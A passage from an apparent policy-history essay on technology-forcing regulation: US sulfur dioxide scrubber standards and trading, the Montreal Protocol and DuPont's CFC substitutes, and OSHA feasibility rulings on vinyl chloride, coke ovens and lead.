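
| Pounds per million Btu | Low-sulfur coal | High-sulfur coal |
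|---|---|---|
| Emissions without controls | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| Under the 1971 standard | 0.8, no scrubber needed | 1.2, after removing 85% |
| Under the 1979 standard | 0.24, after removing 70% | 0.8, after removing 90% |

The 1979 rule required a company to remove a share of whatever sulfur its coal contained, so switching to cleaner coal no longer helped it avoid a scrubber. Commercial methods of cleaning coal removed less than 30 percent of the sulfur, which was not enough to comply. That left scrubbers as the only option, so the rule was in effect a technology standard.

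Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, says the rule was meant to protect miners' jobs in states with high-sulfur coal. In the best-known attack on the rule, *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued that environmental groups and eastern coal producers had joined forces to get a rule that cost billions of dollars more than necessary. They also thought it could make the air dirtier in some places, because expensive new plants gave companies a reason to keep old ones running.

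The table supports part of their complaint. A plant burning dirty coal could legally emit 0.8 pounds, but a plant whose coal produced only 0.8 pounds without a scrubber still had to buy one. The scrubber would cut the second plant's emissions to 0.24 pounds, but only if a company built the plant. Taylor and colleagues report that fewer companies bought scrubbers than Congress had expected, because many relied on existing plants that the new standard did not cover.

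### The learning curve

A learning curve describes how the cost of a technology falls as people install more of it. The usual formula is:

cost = a × (cumulative capacity)^(−b)

Here cumulative capacity is everything installed so far, a is a constant that sets the starting level, and b measures how quickly cost falls. Doubling the capacity multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

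Rubin, Taylor and colleagues (2004), in *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis*, estimated a learning rate of 11 percent for the capital cost of wet limestone scrubbers, so each doubling of capacity multiplies the cost by 0.89 (b ≈ 0.17). After three doublings, capacity is eight times as large and the cost has fallen by about 30 percent (0.89³ ≈ 0.70). Halving the cost takes about six doublings, or roughly sixty times the original capacity.

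The cost of a scrubber depends heavily on the size of the plant, the sulfur in its coal and how much the scrubber must remove, so the researchers could not directly compare the bills for old and new scrubbers. They used design studies by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, and the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body. These studies estimated the cost of scrubber designs current at the time, using consistent assumptions. The researchers then adjusted each estimate to the same task, removing 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide from a 500-megawatt plant burning coal with 3.5 percent sulfur. They compared the results with the scrubber capacity installed worldwide, since suppliers also learned from Japanese and German plants.

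The curve starts in 1976, when a scrubber cost $254 per kilowatt in 1997 dollars, or $127 million for the whole plant. The cost fell by about half over two decades. The curve accounts for 79 percent of the variation in cost, but it is based on only a handful of studies. It also leaves out improvements in performance, because the researchers priced only 90 percent removal of sulfur dioxide, while new scrubbers removed 95 percent or more by the early 2000s.

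Expected operating and maintenance costs in the design studies also fell, by 40 percent in 13 years. Taylor and colleagues report actual costs from 88 American plants that had each run a scrubber for at least 12 years. The cost of operating, maintaining and supervising the scrubbers fell by 17 percent each time the total power generated with scrubbers doubled. This drop is better evidence of learning from experience than the fall in capital cost, because these plants already had their scrubbers and could benefit less from new designs.

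### Early cost increases and forecasts

The 11 percent learning curve starts in 1976, after several years of breakdowns. Rubin and Yeh later found that the estimated cost of a scrubber rose during the technology's first years before it began to fall. That fits the experience at Phillips, where the company kept having to pay for modifications.

An early rise in cost can make a forecast wrong for a long time. Suppose a regulator expects scrubbers to cost 100 at first and to get 11 percent cheaper with each doubling, but the cost rises to 150 over the first two doublings and then falls at the expected rate. It takes another three and a half doublings to get back to 100, by which time the regulator had expected a cost of about 53. A regulator who knows only about the later decline will therefore promise savings too soon, and someone who judges the rule after two doublings may conclude that it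 has failed because the savings haven't begun yet.

Rubin and colleagues expect learning to level off, typically after 30 to 40 years, so a forecast that extends the same learning rate for a century would underestimate the cost of a mature technology.

### Installation, research and the fall in cost

A learning curve shows that cost fell as capacity grew, which could happen even if nobody learned anything from installing scrubbers. Suppose capacity doubles every 3.4 years, while better materials from other industries cut the cost of a scrubber by 3.4 percent a year. The cost then falls by 11 percent per doubling, which fits a learning curve perfectly, but it would fall just as fast if new scrubbers were banned.

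With most products, a further problem is that a lower price leads people to buy more. This matters less for scrubbers, since power companies bought them because of regulation. Scrubber capacity began to grow in each country when that country adopted strict limits, so we can reasonably conclude that regulation caused the installations. It is harder to tell how much the installations reduced the cost, because governments were also paying for research, and competition may have pushed down prices as the number of American suppliers grew from one to sixteen during the 1970s. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that cumulative capacity in their formula stands in for all of these influences.

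Taylor and colleagues used patent counts to separate the effect of regulation on invention from that of public research. The federal government had funded research on sulfur dioxide control since 1955, but inventors filed no more than four relevant US patents a year until the late 1960s. After 1970 the annual count never fell below 76. In a regression on a carefully screened set of patents, the timing of new and expected laws explained 64 percent of the year-to-year variation in patenting. In a broader set covering a longer period, laws explained 39 percent and public research spending only 4 percent.

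The regression exaggerates the contrast between regulation and research spending. The researchers decided how long inventors were likely to be responding to each law, which gave them some freedom to fit the data that they did not have with research spending. A patent count also misses much of what public research achieved. In 1972 the EPA paid for three prototype scrubbers at the Shawnee power plant in Kentucky, a facility that Taylor and colleagues call key to the technology in use today. The agency later increased its research partly because it feared that the courts would find scrubbers inadequately demonstrated. The rule was therefore one reason for the research, so it is somewhat artificial to treat the two as rival explanations.

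The jump in patents after 1970 is still hard to explain without regulation. Fifteen years of public research had produced very little commercial invention while nobody had to buy the result. Taylor and colleagues conclude that a government that funds research and waits for the technology to mature will either wait a long time or depend on other countries to develop it.

The second possibility can work quite well for the country that waits. Power plants control nitrogen oxides with a different technology, selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn them into nitrogen. Japan required strict controls in the 1970s and Germany in the mid-1980s, but American coal plants did not install their first units until 1993. In the early 1980s American engineers had planned expensive, cautious designs because they did not know how well the catalysts would work with high-sulfur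 coal. Foreign experience and later American use showed that cheaper designs would work, and catalyst prices halved during the 1990s. The United States got cheaper equipment by waiting only because Japan and Germany had acted earlier, and the delay meant more than a decade of extra pollution.

Strict rules can also discourage work on alternatives. In the early 1970s, when cleaning coal before burning it could help a new plant comply, inventors filed many patents on coal cleaning. Those filings fell steeply after the 1979 standard, which cleaning alone could not meet, and inventors put more effort into dry scrubbers, a cheaper type that suited low-sulfur coal.

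### Sulfur trading after 1990

In 1990 Congress repealed the percentage requirement and capped total emissions. From 1995 the dirtiest plants needed an allowance for every ton of sulfur dioxide they emitted, and in 2000 the programme expanded to most other plants. The final cap was 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. A company that cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that found cuts expensive.

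Low-sulfur coal was the cheapest way for many companies to cut emissions. Most of it came from remote parts of the West, and railway deregulation had made it much cheaper to ship. Popp cites an estimate that scrubbers accounted for 45 percent of the emission cuts in 1995 and fuel switching for 55 percent. Analysts had expected allowances to cost $250 to $350 a ton in the first phase, but the price soon fell to around $100.

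This strengthens Ackerman and Hassler's case, since the 1979 rule had made cleaner coal almost useless for compliance at new plants. But the argument relies partly on hindsight. In the mid-1970s the EPA and the Pennsylvania companies agreed that low-sulfur coal would be scarce for at least five years, and cheap rail transport came later. A rule that let companies choose how to comply would have worked whether low-sulfur coal was scarce or easy to get.

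Trading made compliance cheaper, but it also led companies to buy fewer scrubbers than suppliers had hoped. The expected market for dry scrubbers disappeared, and suppliers and the power industry cut their research. Taylor and colleagues find that most of the improvement in cost and performance came before 1990, and conclude that the older standards did at least as much for innovation as trading did. According to the law blog Legal Planet (2012), Taylor found in a later study that American trading programmes had not stimulated innovation and may have slowed it.

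Popp agrees that inventors patented more before 1990, but he argues that they were trying to make scrubbers cheaper to run rather than better at removing sulfur dioxide. Under the 1979 standard, a company gained nothing by removing more than the required percentage, whereas under trading each extra ton removed was worth the price of an allowance. He tested this with data on 180 scrubbers and a measure of accumulated patents that weighted each patent most heavily four years after it was granted.

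| | Patents before 1990 | Patents from 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving in running costs per plant, per patent | $4,077 | $6,445 |
| Gain in removal efficiency, per patent | 0.0003 points | 0.024 points |

The average scrubber cost about $3 million a year to run, so a single patent saved little, but inventors obtained about 70 patents a year. Forty-four percent of the scrubbers installed under the 1979 standard removed exactly 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide, while 73 percent of those installed under the 1990 law removed at least 95 percent.

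Companies clearly bought more efficient scrubbers after 1990, but Popp's evidence that new inventions made this possible is weaker. Scrubbers that removed 95 percent were already available by 1989, and 17 percent of the plants under the 1979 standard had bought one that good. Popp also used allowance prices, coal prices and the passage of time to estimate his measure of 1990s patents, then used that estimate to explain efficiency. The result may therefore reflect companies choosing better scrubbers because allowances were valuable, rather than the effect of the patents.

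Other economists doubt that the older rules made scrubbers cheaper at all. Popp reports that *Empirical evidence of advances in scrubber technology* (Bellas 1998) found no significant sign of technical progress in scrubbers installed by 1992. Scrubbers installed under the 1990 law were cheaper to buy and run than older ones, but costs seem to have dropped once rather than declined steadily. *The Secondary Benefits of Market-Based Environmental Regulation* (Bellas and Lange 2004) suggests that this drop may have happened because the 1990 law made scrubbers compete with other ways of cutting emissions.

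These findings conflict with the 11 percent learning curve, probably because the studies used different data. Rubin and colleagues estimated the cost of the same hypothetical plant each time, while Bellas studied real plants, which differ in so many ways that gradual improvement would be hard to detect. He also modeled technical progress as a simple time trend, which would miss progress that came in bursts. Design studies like those Rubin and colleagues used can be too optimistic, but they say that others had checked the capital cost estimates against plants actually built. This makes it more likely than not that costs really fell, though perhaps less regularly than the curve implies.

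Companies also try harder to cut the cost of complying when they have to bear it themselves. Scrubbers use electricity that the plant could otherwise sell. Bellas and Lange (2008), in *Impacts of Market-based Environmental and Generation Policy on Scrubber Electricity Usage*, found that this use fell by 35 to 45 percent where states had restructured their electricity markets, while sulfur trading had no similar effect. A regulated monopoly can usually pass such costs on to its customers, as the EPA had expected Duquesne Light to do, so it has less reason to reduce them than a company that has to compete on price.

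## The Montreal Protocol and the replacement of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They came into commercial use in 1928 as refrigerants, replacing poisonous or flammable chemicals. They were cheap and reacted with almost nothing, so companies later used them in air conditioners, aerosol sprays and foams, and to clean electronic parts. In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break down there and release chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

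The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Synthesis Report* (1989), which drew on the work of several hundred experts, each 1 percent loss of ozone would raise non-melanoma skin cancer by 3 percent and eventually leave another 100,000 people blind from cataracts.

In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production and consumption, and by 1992 the industrial countries had agreed to end almost all of it. Unlike power companies that had to buy scrubbers, the companies that made CFCs could hope to profit from the replacements. Writers still disagree about whether the treaty led industry to develop substitutes or was possible only because industry was already developing them. Dugoua (2023) sets out both views in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*. Richard Benedick, the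 chief American negotiator, thought the treaty was pushing industry to do what had seemed impossible two years before. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives.

### How ready the substitutes were

Each view fits some uses of CFCs better than others. UNEP's technology panel described the position in 1989, two years after the treaty:

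| Use | Share of world CFC use | State of substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 25% | New designs possible for many products, but up to 15–20 years to replace existing equipment |
| Foams | 25% | Cut of 60–70% feasible by 1993, largely dependent on new chemicals |
| Cleaning solvents | 16% | Many partial options, with full replacement feasible by 2000 |
| Aerosols | Part of the remaining third | Available for all but some medical and minor uses |

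CFCs were easy to replace in aerosol sprays. The US banned most CFC sprays by 1978, and companies switched to pumps or other propellants. Lee and colleagues describe CFC substitutes as one of the most often cited successes of technology forcing, but their examples are propellants and pumps that cost less than what they replaced. Dugoua finds hardly any patents on the main chemical substitutes in those years, so the aerosol bans do not seem to have forced much invention.

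CFCs were harder to replace in cooling. A refrigerant has to evaporate and condense at the right temperatures and pressures, so chemists looked for molecules similar to CFCs but with less chlorine. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon, which does less damage to ozone. Replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon, which contains no chlorine.

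Chemists had known of many potential CFC replacements for decades, at least on paper. But nobody had made most of them in bulk, tested whether breathing them for years was safe, or redesigned equipment to run on them. In March 1988 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, was testing HFC-134a as a refrigerant and expected the safety tests to take at least five years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, the company had just abandoned a promising electronics solvent because it proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

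### DuPont's research stops and restarts

DuPont began looking for substitutes for CFCs in the mid-1970s. It identified HFC-134a as a candidate in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. The same year, the EPA proposed limiting CFCs in uses other than aerosols and eventually banning them. DuPont helped set up an industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the plan.

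The threat of regulation soon faded. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, disliked new regulation, and the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss from about 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Dugoua, drawing on Edward Parson's 2003 history of ozone policy, writes that manufacturers generally ended such programmes around 1981. They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of a rule that would make anyone buy them.

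DuPont and its critics largely agree that a lack of regulatory pressure held back alternatives to CFCs. In its hostile case study *Du Pont*, Greenpeace accuses the company of suspending research because it knew that no political pressure was coming. DuPont said in September 1986 that neither the market nor regulatory policy had given it the incentive to commercialise the alternatives. It thought companies could introduce them in volume in about five years with the right incentives.

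By then DuPont was changing course. In 1985 British scientists had reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole", which no model had predicted. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), two DuPont scientists began a review in June 1986 and found that continued growth in CFC production would significantly deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tried. Senior managers accepted their advice to support a worldwide limit at existing levels.

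The five-year estimate also strengthened the case for going further, since the industry had now conceded that replacements were possible. The estimate proved fairly accurate. DuPont's researchers had filed 20 patents for HFC refrigerants by the end of 1989, and the company sold its first HFC blends in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*.

### A treaty that governments could tighten

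The 1987 protocol limited five CFCs as a group. It counted a country's consumption as:

consumption = sum over the five CFCs of (production + imports − exports) × ozone-depleting potential

A substance's ozone-depleting potential is the damage a kilogram of it does to the ozone layer, relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. Because cuts were measured this way, a government could start with the uses that were easiest to replace. Companies could also use much less CFC by recycling it and reducing leaks. Dugoua therefore describes the first cuts as cheap and the later ones as increasingly expensive and uncertain.

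The 1987 target was only partly technology-forcing. It reflected what the industry thought it could achieve with enough research, and negotiators had tried and failed to agree on a full ban. The forcing came from later decisions:

| Decision | Requirement for industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFC use by 1998 |
| London, 1990 | End CFC production by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End it by 1996, with exemptions |

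The protocol made such changes fairly easy. The parties can bring forward the deadline for a substance already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and this adjustment binds every party without further ratification. Adding a substance takes a formal amendment, which each country has to ratify. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023), an admiring account, sums up the approach as "start small and progressively strengthen".

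Article 6 of the protocol requires the parties to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, after expert panels have reported on the science and technology. For the first review, 110 experts from 22 countries prepared the technology report, with separate groups covering refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and fire extinguishers. They called a change feasible if it would not substantially harm the product's performance or reliability, and left cost to an economics panel. The report gave governments much more detail than the EPA had about car emissions in 1972.

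The technology panel concluded that the world could cut CFCs by at least 95 percent by 2000. But it assumed that the HCFCs and HFCs then in testing would prove acceptable, and final test results were at least three years away. So when the parties agreed in London in June 1990 to end production, they were relying on chemicals that had not yet been shown to be safe.

Trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join. The protocol limited CFC trade with countries outside it and threatened to ban products those countries made with CFCs, so a country could not easily stay out and take over the market. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply. They pointed out that industrial countries used more than 80 percent of CFCs, and at a meeting in London the richer governments agreed to a fund to help pay for the poorer countries' transition. The richer countries also promised to help them get access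 to technology but rejected compulsory licensing, a decision that protected DuPont and its main rivals.

From 1992 the parties could exempt uses that were necessary for health or safety, or critical to society, and had no feasible alternative. Asthma inhalers were the main example. Companies still looked for another propellant despite the exemption. The most frequently cited patent in Dugoua's data covers an aerosol that combines HFC-134a with the asthma drug salbutamol.

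Dugoua uses this history to answer a pessimistic theory from the economist Scott Barrett, who showed in 1994 that many countries will join an environmental treaty only if cutting pollution is so cheap that they would do much of it anyway. Dugoua's answer is that early cuts can make later ones cheaper. Suppose a country values each of two cuts at 5, and the first costs 2 and the second 8. It will agree only to the first. If companies learn enough from the first cut to lower the cost of the second to 4, the country will agree to both.

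A treaty like this could also discourage research if companies expect their progress to bring stricter rules (the ratchet effect), as in Yao's model of the car industry. But CFC makers had less reason to hold back because they expected to sell the replacements.

### Why DuPont supported controls

DuPont said it had followed the science, and the events of March 1988 support this. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, had written to the Senate that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Then an international panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week.

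Science only partly explains why DuPont backed an international limit on CFCs in 1986, since the company still saw no immediate danger and described the uncertainties as large. The ozone hole had alarmed the public, and DuPont's environmental manager expected strict American rules unless the industry acted. A treaty would also bind foreign competitors. American producers had already lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays.

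Producers also stood to make money from substitutes. The price of CFCs had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, and the main types earned little. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill and capital to make them. Customers would pay that much only if governments restricted CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe therefore think commercial advantage played a large part in the decision. Some European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough.

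However, DuPont seemed in no hurry to profit from the transition. It wanted the change to take 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. Smith (1998) describes DuPont as lobbying between 1986 and 1988 for a binding agreement and then a stronger one, but given Heckert's letter, it can hardly have lobbied for the stronger one before March 1988. CFCs also brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, so it could afford to lose the business.

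Fear of lawsuits may have influenced DuPont. In 1975 it had promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health, and breaking that promise would have looked bad in court. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, attached no importance to this motive. The threat of regulation seems to best explain DuPont's decision in 1986, and the new measurements seem to best explain how quickly it decided in 1988. The prospect of selling substitutes made both decisions easier.

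### Electronics companies that stopped using the solvent

Electronics companies used CFC-113 to wash circuit boards after soldering, mainly to remove flux, a substance that helps solder stick. DuPont hoped to sell them a new solvent to use in much the same way. Instead, many companies began washing boards with water-based solutions or changed their soldering process so that the boards needed no cleaning. A no-clean process can save money because the company no longer buys solvent or runs a cleaning step.

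These companies expected to lose CFC-113 sooner or later, so they did not wait for DuPont. The environmental manager of one company told Maxwell and Briscoe, "We figured we would be better off moving at our own pace." The switch took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

A regulator who asked only chemical companies about substitutes for CFC-113 would have heard mostly about other solvents, but the sector panels could consider a wider range of options. In 1989 UNEP reported that industry expected HCFCs to take over up to 30 percent of the CFC market and HFCs another 10 percent, while changes to products and processes would meet the remaining 60 percent of demand. The protocol left the choice to users, as a performance standard does.

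### Forecast and actual costs

Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared forecasts of the cost of limiting CFCs in the US with estimates based on later market prices. He looked at marginal cost, the cost of giving up one more kilogram. When a limit makes CFCs scarce, their price rises until enough users switch to something else. If a kilogram costs $1 to make and sells for $5, the last user to switch must be spending about $4 per kilogram to do so.

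| | Forecasts of May 1986 | Forecasts of August 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 and CFC-12 | Much too high | Apparently too low |
| CFC-113 | Slightly too low | Apparently too low |

The result for CFC-113 can be reconciled with the experience of the electronics companies, because a marginal cost is the cost to the last user to switch. Some factories could have saved money while others, with parts that were hard to clean any other way, paid a great deal.

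Forecasters who had been too pessimistic about the main refrigerants before the treaty became too optimistic within a year of it, possibly because DuPont and others had by then announced that substitutes were coming, and forecasters underestimated how long users would need to adopt them. A government could reasonably have expected the 1986 forecasts to be too high, but it would have been wrong to discount every later forecast in the same way.

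Existing equipment was probably the most expensive part of moving quickly. CFCs made up a small share of the cost of a new refrigerator, so even a much more expensive coolant added little to the price. But a car or supermarket cooling system built for CFC-12 could last well beyond 1996. *The High Cost Of Cool*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much regulation, forecast that the phase-out would cost American users of refrigeration and air conditioning $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years. That figure is a critic's estimate made in advance and doesn't measure what users paid, but it identifies a real cost of bringing the deadline forward, since owners had less time to wear out their old machines.

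### Patents and articles on substitutes

Dugoua tested whether the treaty led to more research on CFC substitutes. She searched US patents and scientific articles for every name chemists used for 14 possible substitutes. For comparison, she also searched for 28 hazardous air pollutants, industrial chemicals with many similar uses but no connection to ozone. If research on substitutes had grown only because chemical research was growing in general, mentions of the pollutants should have risen too.

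She estimated how much more the yearly number of patents and articles rose for substitutes than for the pollutants after 1987. Her main model also accounted for the documents' subjects. For the average substitute, the extra rise was about 21 patents a year up to 1992, an increase of almost 400 percent from 5.4 a year before the treaty. For articles, it was about 13 a year up to 1995, an increase of more than 500 percent from 2.2.

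These figures exaggerate the growth in separate inventions, because about 40 percent of the patents mention more than one substitute and are counted once for each. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 substitutes as a single group and used the synthetic control method to compare it with a weighted mix of pollutants that had followed a similar path before the treaty. With this method she estimated increases of about 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for articles, which are more reliable figures.

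She also checked whether companies had been hiding finished substitutes. Once the treaty created a market, a company with a secret process would have rushed to patent it before a rival did. Monthly patent counts rose gradually instead of jumping, and the increase became statistically significant in 1989. DuPont and Allied, another American producer, filed some important patents within weeks of the treaty, so they had a head start on certain technologies. But most of their patents came later. Of the 566 companies that took out patents on substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had never done so before.

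Public alarm about the ozone hole grew at the same time and could also explain the rise in patents. But Dugoua found that patents also rose for six substitutes used only in industrial applications that consumers never see, so consumer pressure is an unlikely cause. The hole also made further regulation more likely, however, and companies may have been responding to that prospect.

She chose the 28 pollutants because their trends before 1987 were closest to those of the substitutes, so the match is not independent evidence that the two groups would have stayed alike without the controls. Her estimates also combine the effects of the 1987 treaty, the later amendments and the national laws that implemented them. They support the claim that the controls together increased research, but cannot show how much the modest first target would have achieved alone. Still, the increase is large, and patenting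 had barely changed during the previous decade, when companies knew about the danger but did not expect a rule.

### Substitutes that damaged ozone or the climate

HCFCs still contain chlorine, so they were only a partial solution. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand with them and warned Congress that even the possibility of a ban would discourage investment. The concern was reasonable, since a new plant could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take years to pay for itself. But guaranteeing HCFC sales for long enough to satisfy investors would also have prolonged the damage to the ozone layer. Congress restricted HCFCs anyway in 1990, with an eventual ban on HCFC-22, and the parties to the protocol added HCFCs to its controls in 1992.

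HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a causes more than a thousand times as much warming as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. In the 1990s carmakers were rapidly switching to HFC-134a for air conditioning, though some of their executives doubted it would remain acceptable. In 2016 the protocol's parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down HFCs too, so many users faced a second change of refrigerant.

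Governments knew about the warming effect when they chose to replace CFCs quickly. DuPont discussed CFCs as greenhouse gases in a 1986 statement, and by 1989 UNEP was publishing estimates of the proposed substitutes' warming potential. The parties also asked their experts to evaluate it further. CFCs were then causing 20 to 25 percent of the warming effect of human activity, and most of the substitutes were much less harmful per kilogram.

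Waiting for a substitute that harmed neither ozone nor climate would therefore probably have done more damage than temporarily using HFCs. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the protocol with halting 99 percent of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, which are also powerful greenhouse gases. But the parties could have limited HFCs earlier, before carmakers and other users designed a generation of equipment around them.

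## Vinyl chloride and the legal meaning of feasible

The Montreal Protocol exempted some uses of CFCs that had no feasible alternative. American workplace law also limits regulators to what is feasible. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 tells the Secretary of Labor to limit exposure to a toxic substance to the level that best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible". How much new technology such a limit can force companies to develop depends on what courts accept as feasible, and one of the early cases on this question concerned vinyl chloride.

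Vinyl chloride is a gas that manufacturers turn into polyvinyl chloride (PVC), the plastic in pipes, flooring and vinyl records. In 1974 about 6,500 Americans worked in plants that made the gas or the plastic.

### From 500 parts per million to 1

In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich told government scientists that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a liver cancer that struck no more than 30 Americans a year. By May, companies had reported 13 deaths across the industry.

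*OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975) describes warnings that went back years. In the late 1950s Dow Chemical found liver damage in rabbits exposed to 100 parts per million (ppm) of vinyl chloride. It cut the limit in its own plants to 50 ppm in 1961 and recommended that other companies do the same, but none did. In January 1973 manufacturers learned in confidence that European researchers had found cancers in rats exposed to 250 ppm, but did not tell the government's workplace health institute for six months.

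The existing limit was 500 ppm, although the industry's own guideline since 1963 had been an average of 200 ppm. In April 1974 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set an emergency limit of 50 ppm. Days later, an industry-funded study found angiosarcoma in mice exposed to that level. In October OSHA set a final limit of 1 ppm averaged over eight hours, roughly the lowest level instruments could detect. Companies had to use engineering controls and safer working methods as far as feasible, and give workers respirators if those were not enough.

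The manufacturers said they could never reach 1 ppm by engineering, and consultants for their trade association warned that shutting down the industry could eliminate around two million jobs. The manufacturers also relied on a report that the consulting firm Foster D. Snell had written for the Secretary. Snell estimated that the price of vinyl chloride would rise from 7.41 to 7.69 cents a pound if plants cut average exposure to between 2 and 5 ppm, but to 12.71 cents if they had to make it undetectable. Removing the last few parts per million would therefore add about eighteen times as much to the price as all the earlier reductions. Snell doubted that engineers could get PVC plants below 10 to 15 ppm.

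OSHA admitted that no plant was known to have reached 1 ppm and that everyone's forecasts were largely guesswork. It expected companies to reach that level eventually for most jobs, most of the time. Goodrich had already cut average exposure at several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within months.

A federal appeals court in New York upheld the rule in January 1975. In *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*, Clark (1975) held that OSHA could require companies to develop new technology, and wrote that the companies "need more faith in their own technological potentialities". He pointed out that manufacturers had also called the 50 ppm limit impossible and then made vast improvements in weeks. Many plants still sent workers into the reaction vessels to chip off residue by hand, while others used machines or high-pressure water.

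Environmental Law Reporter thought the medical evidence amply supported 1 ppm but criticised the court for giving feasibility so little attention. It quoted an observer who doubted that "three cheerleaders telling them they can do it" would make compliance easier. The criticism is fair, since vinyl chloride levels in even Goodrich's improved plants were twelve times the limit. Clark's stronger argument was that respirators could protect workers wherever engineering controls fell short.

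The companies found a way to comply. Goodrich developed a process that removes leftover gas from the plastic before workers handle it, and licensed the process to competitors. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, reported that the industry had spent only about a quarter of the forecast cost. Snell based its estimates on visits to plants in 1974, so it probably could not have estimated the cost of a process not yet in commercial use.

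Companies still thought parts of the rule were wasteful. Dow, which had done the most to reduce exposure before the rule, asked OSHA for changes in May 1975. Union Carbide also petitioned the agency to remove "unnecessary and costly restrictions", and asked it to consider the two requests together.

### Technical and economic feasibility

In 1976 OSHA limited workers' exposure to the cancer-causing fumes from coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking. Its main evidence that the limit was feasible came from US Steel's plant in Fairfield, Alabama, considered the cleanest in the country. In three days of tests there, only about a third of the samples met the new limit, although exposures in every type of job met it on at least one day.

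Rosenn (1978), in *American Iron and Steel Institute v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration*, found this sufficient. Fairfield had not yet installed all the controls that the rule required, and other plants had achieved low readings in many jobs. The steel companies argued that OSHA could demand only technology that "looms on today's horizon". The phrase comes from a ruling on metal presses later in 1975, not from the vinyl chloride case. The judges in that ruling meant that OSHA could not reject a safety measure as infeasible if the technology would soon be available. The steel companies treated this minimum duty as a limit on OSHA's power, and Rosenn largely agreed.

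Rosenn also struck down the part of the rule that would have required a company to "research, develop and implement" other controls if it had installed every listed one and still missed the limit in 1980. He held that the Act did not authorise OSHA to order research, and that nobody could judge whether such an open-ended duty was feasible. OSHA could still set a limit that gave companies a reason to do research.

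The appeals court in Washington gave a fuller account of feasibility in 1980, when it reviewed OSHA's limit on lead in workplace air. In *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall*, it set separate tests for technical and economic feasibility:

- Technically, OSHA must show a reasonable possibility that the typical company can meet the limit in most of its operations. It can rely on technology already in use, or on ideas that engineers could refine before the deadline. No plant need ever have met the limit.
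- Economically, OSHA must estimate the costs and show that they are unlikely to threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure. Individual companies may fail. The court quoted an earlier asbestos ruling that accepted the "economic demise" of an employer that had lagged behind its rivals on safety.

If OSHA passes both tests, the burden shifts to employers. A company can seek a temporary exemption, usually for one year and at most three. It can also contest a penalty by proving that the limit is infeasible for a particular operation or for the whole industry. Because companies can seek relief later, the court required only modest proof from OSHA at the start. It sent the rule back for industries where OSHA had not provided even modest proof.

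The court also dealt with a problem that Clark had not addressed. A rule that requires only feasible controls seems impossible to call infeasible. To solve this, the court asked whether OSHA had good grounds to presume that companies could reach the limit without respirators. An employer would have to overcome that presumption before relying on respirators.

Feasibility also affected how much protection OSHA aimed for. The agency generally agreed with a recommendation to keep workers' blood lead below 30 micrograms per 100 grams, but it chose a target of 40 because 30 might be infeasible. Its consultants predicted that about 71 percent of workers would be at or below 40 under the new air limit.

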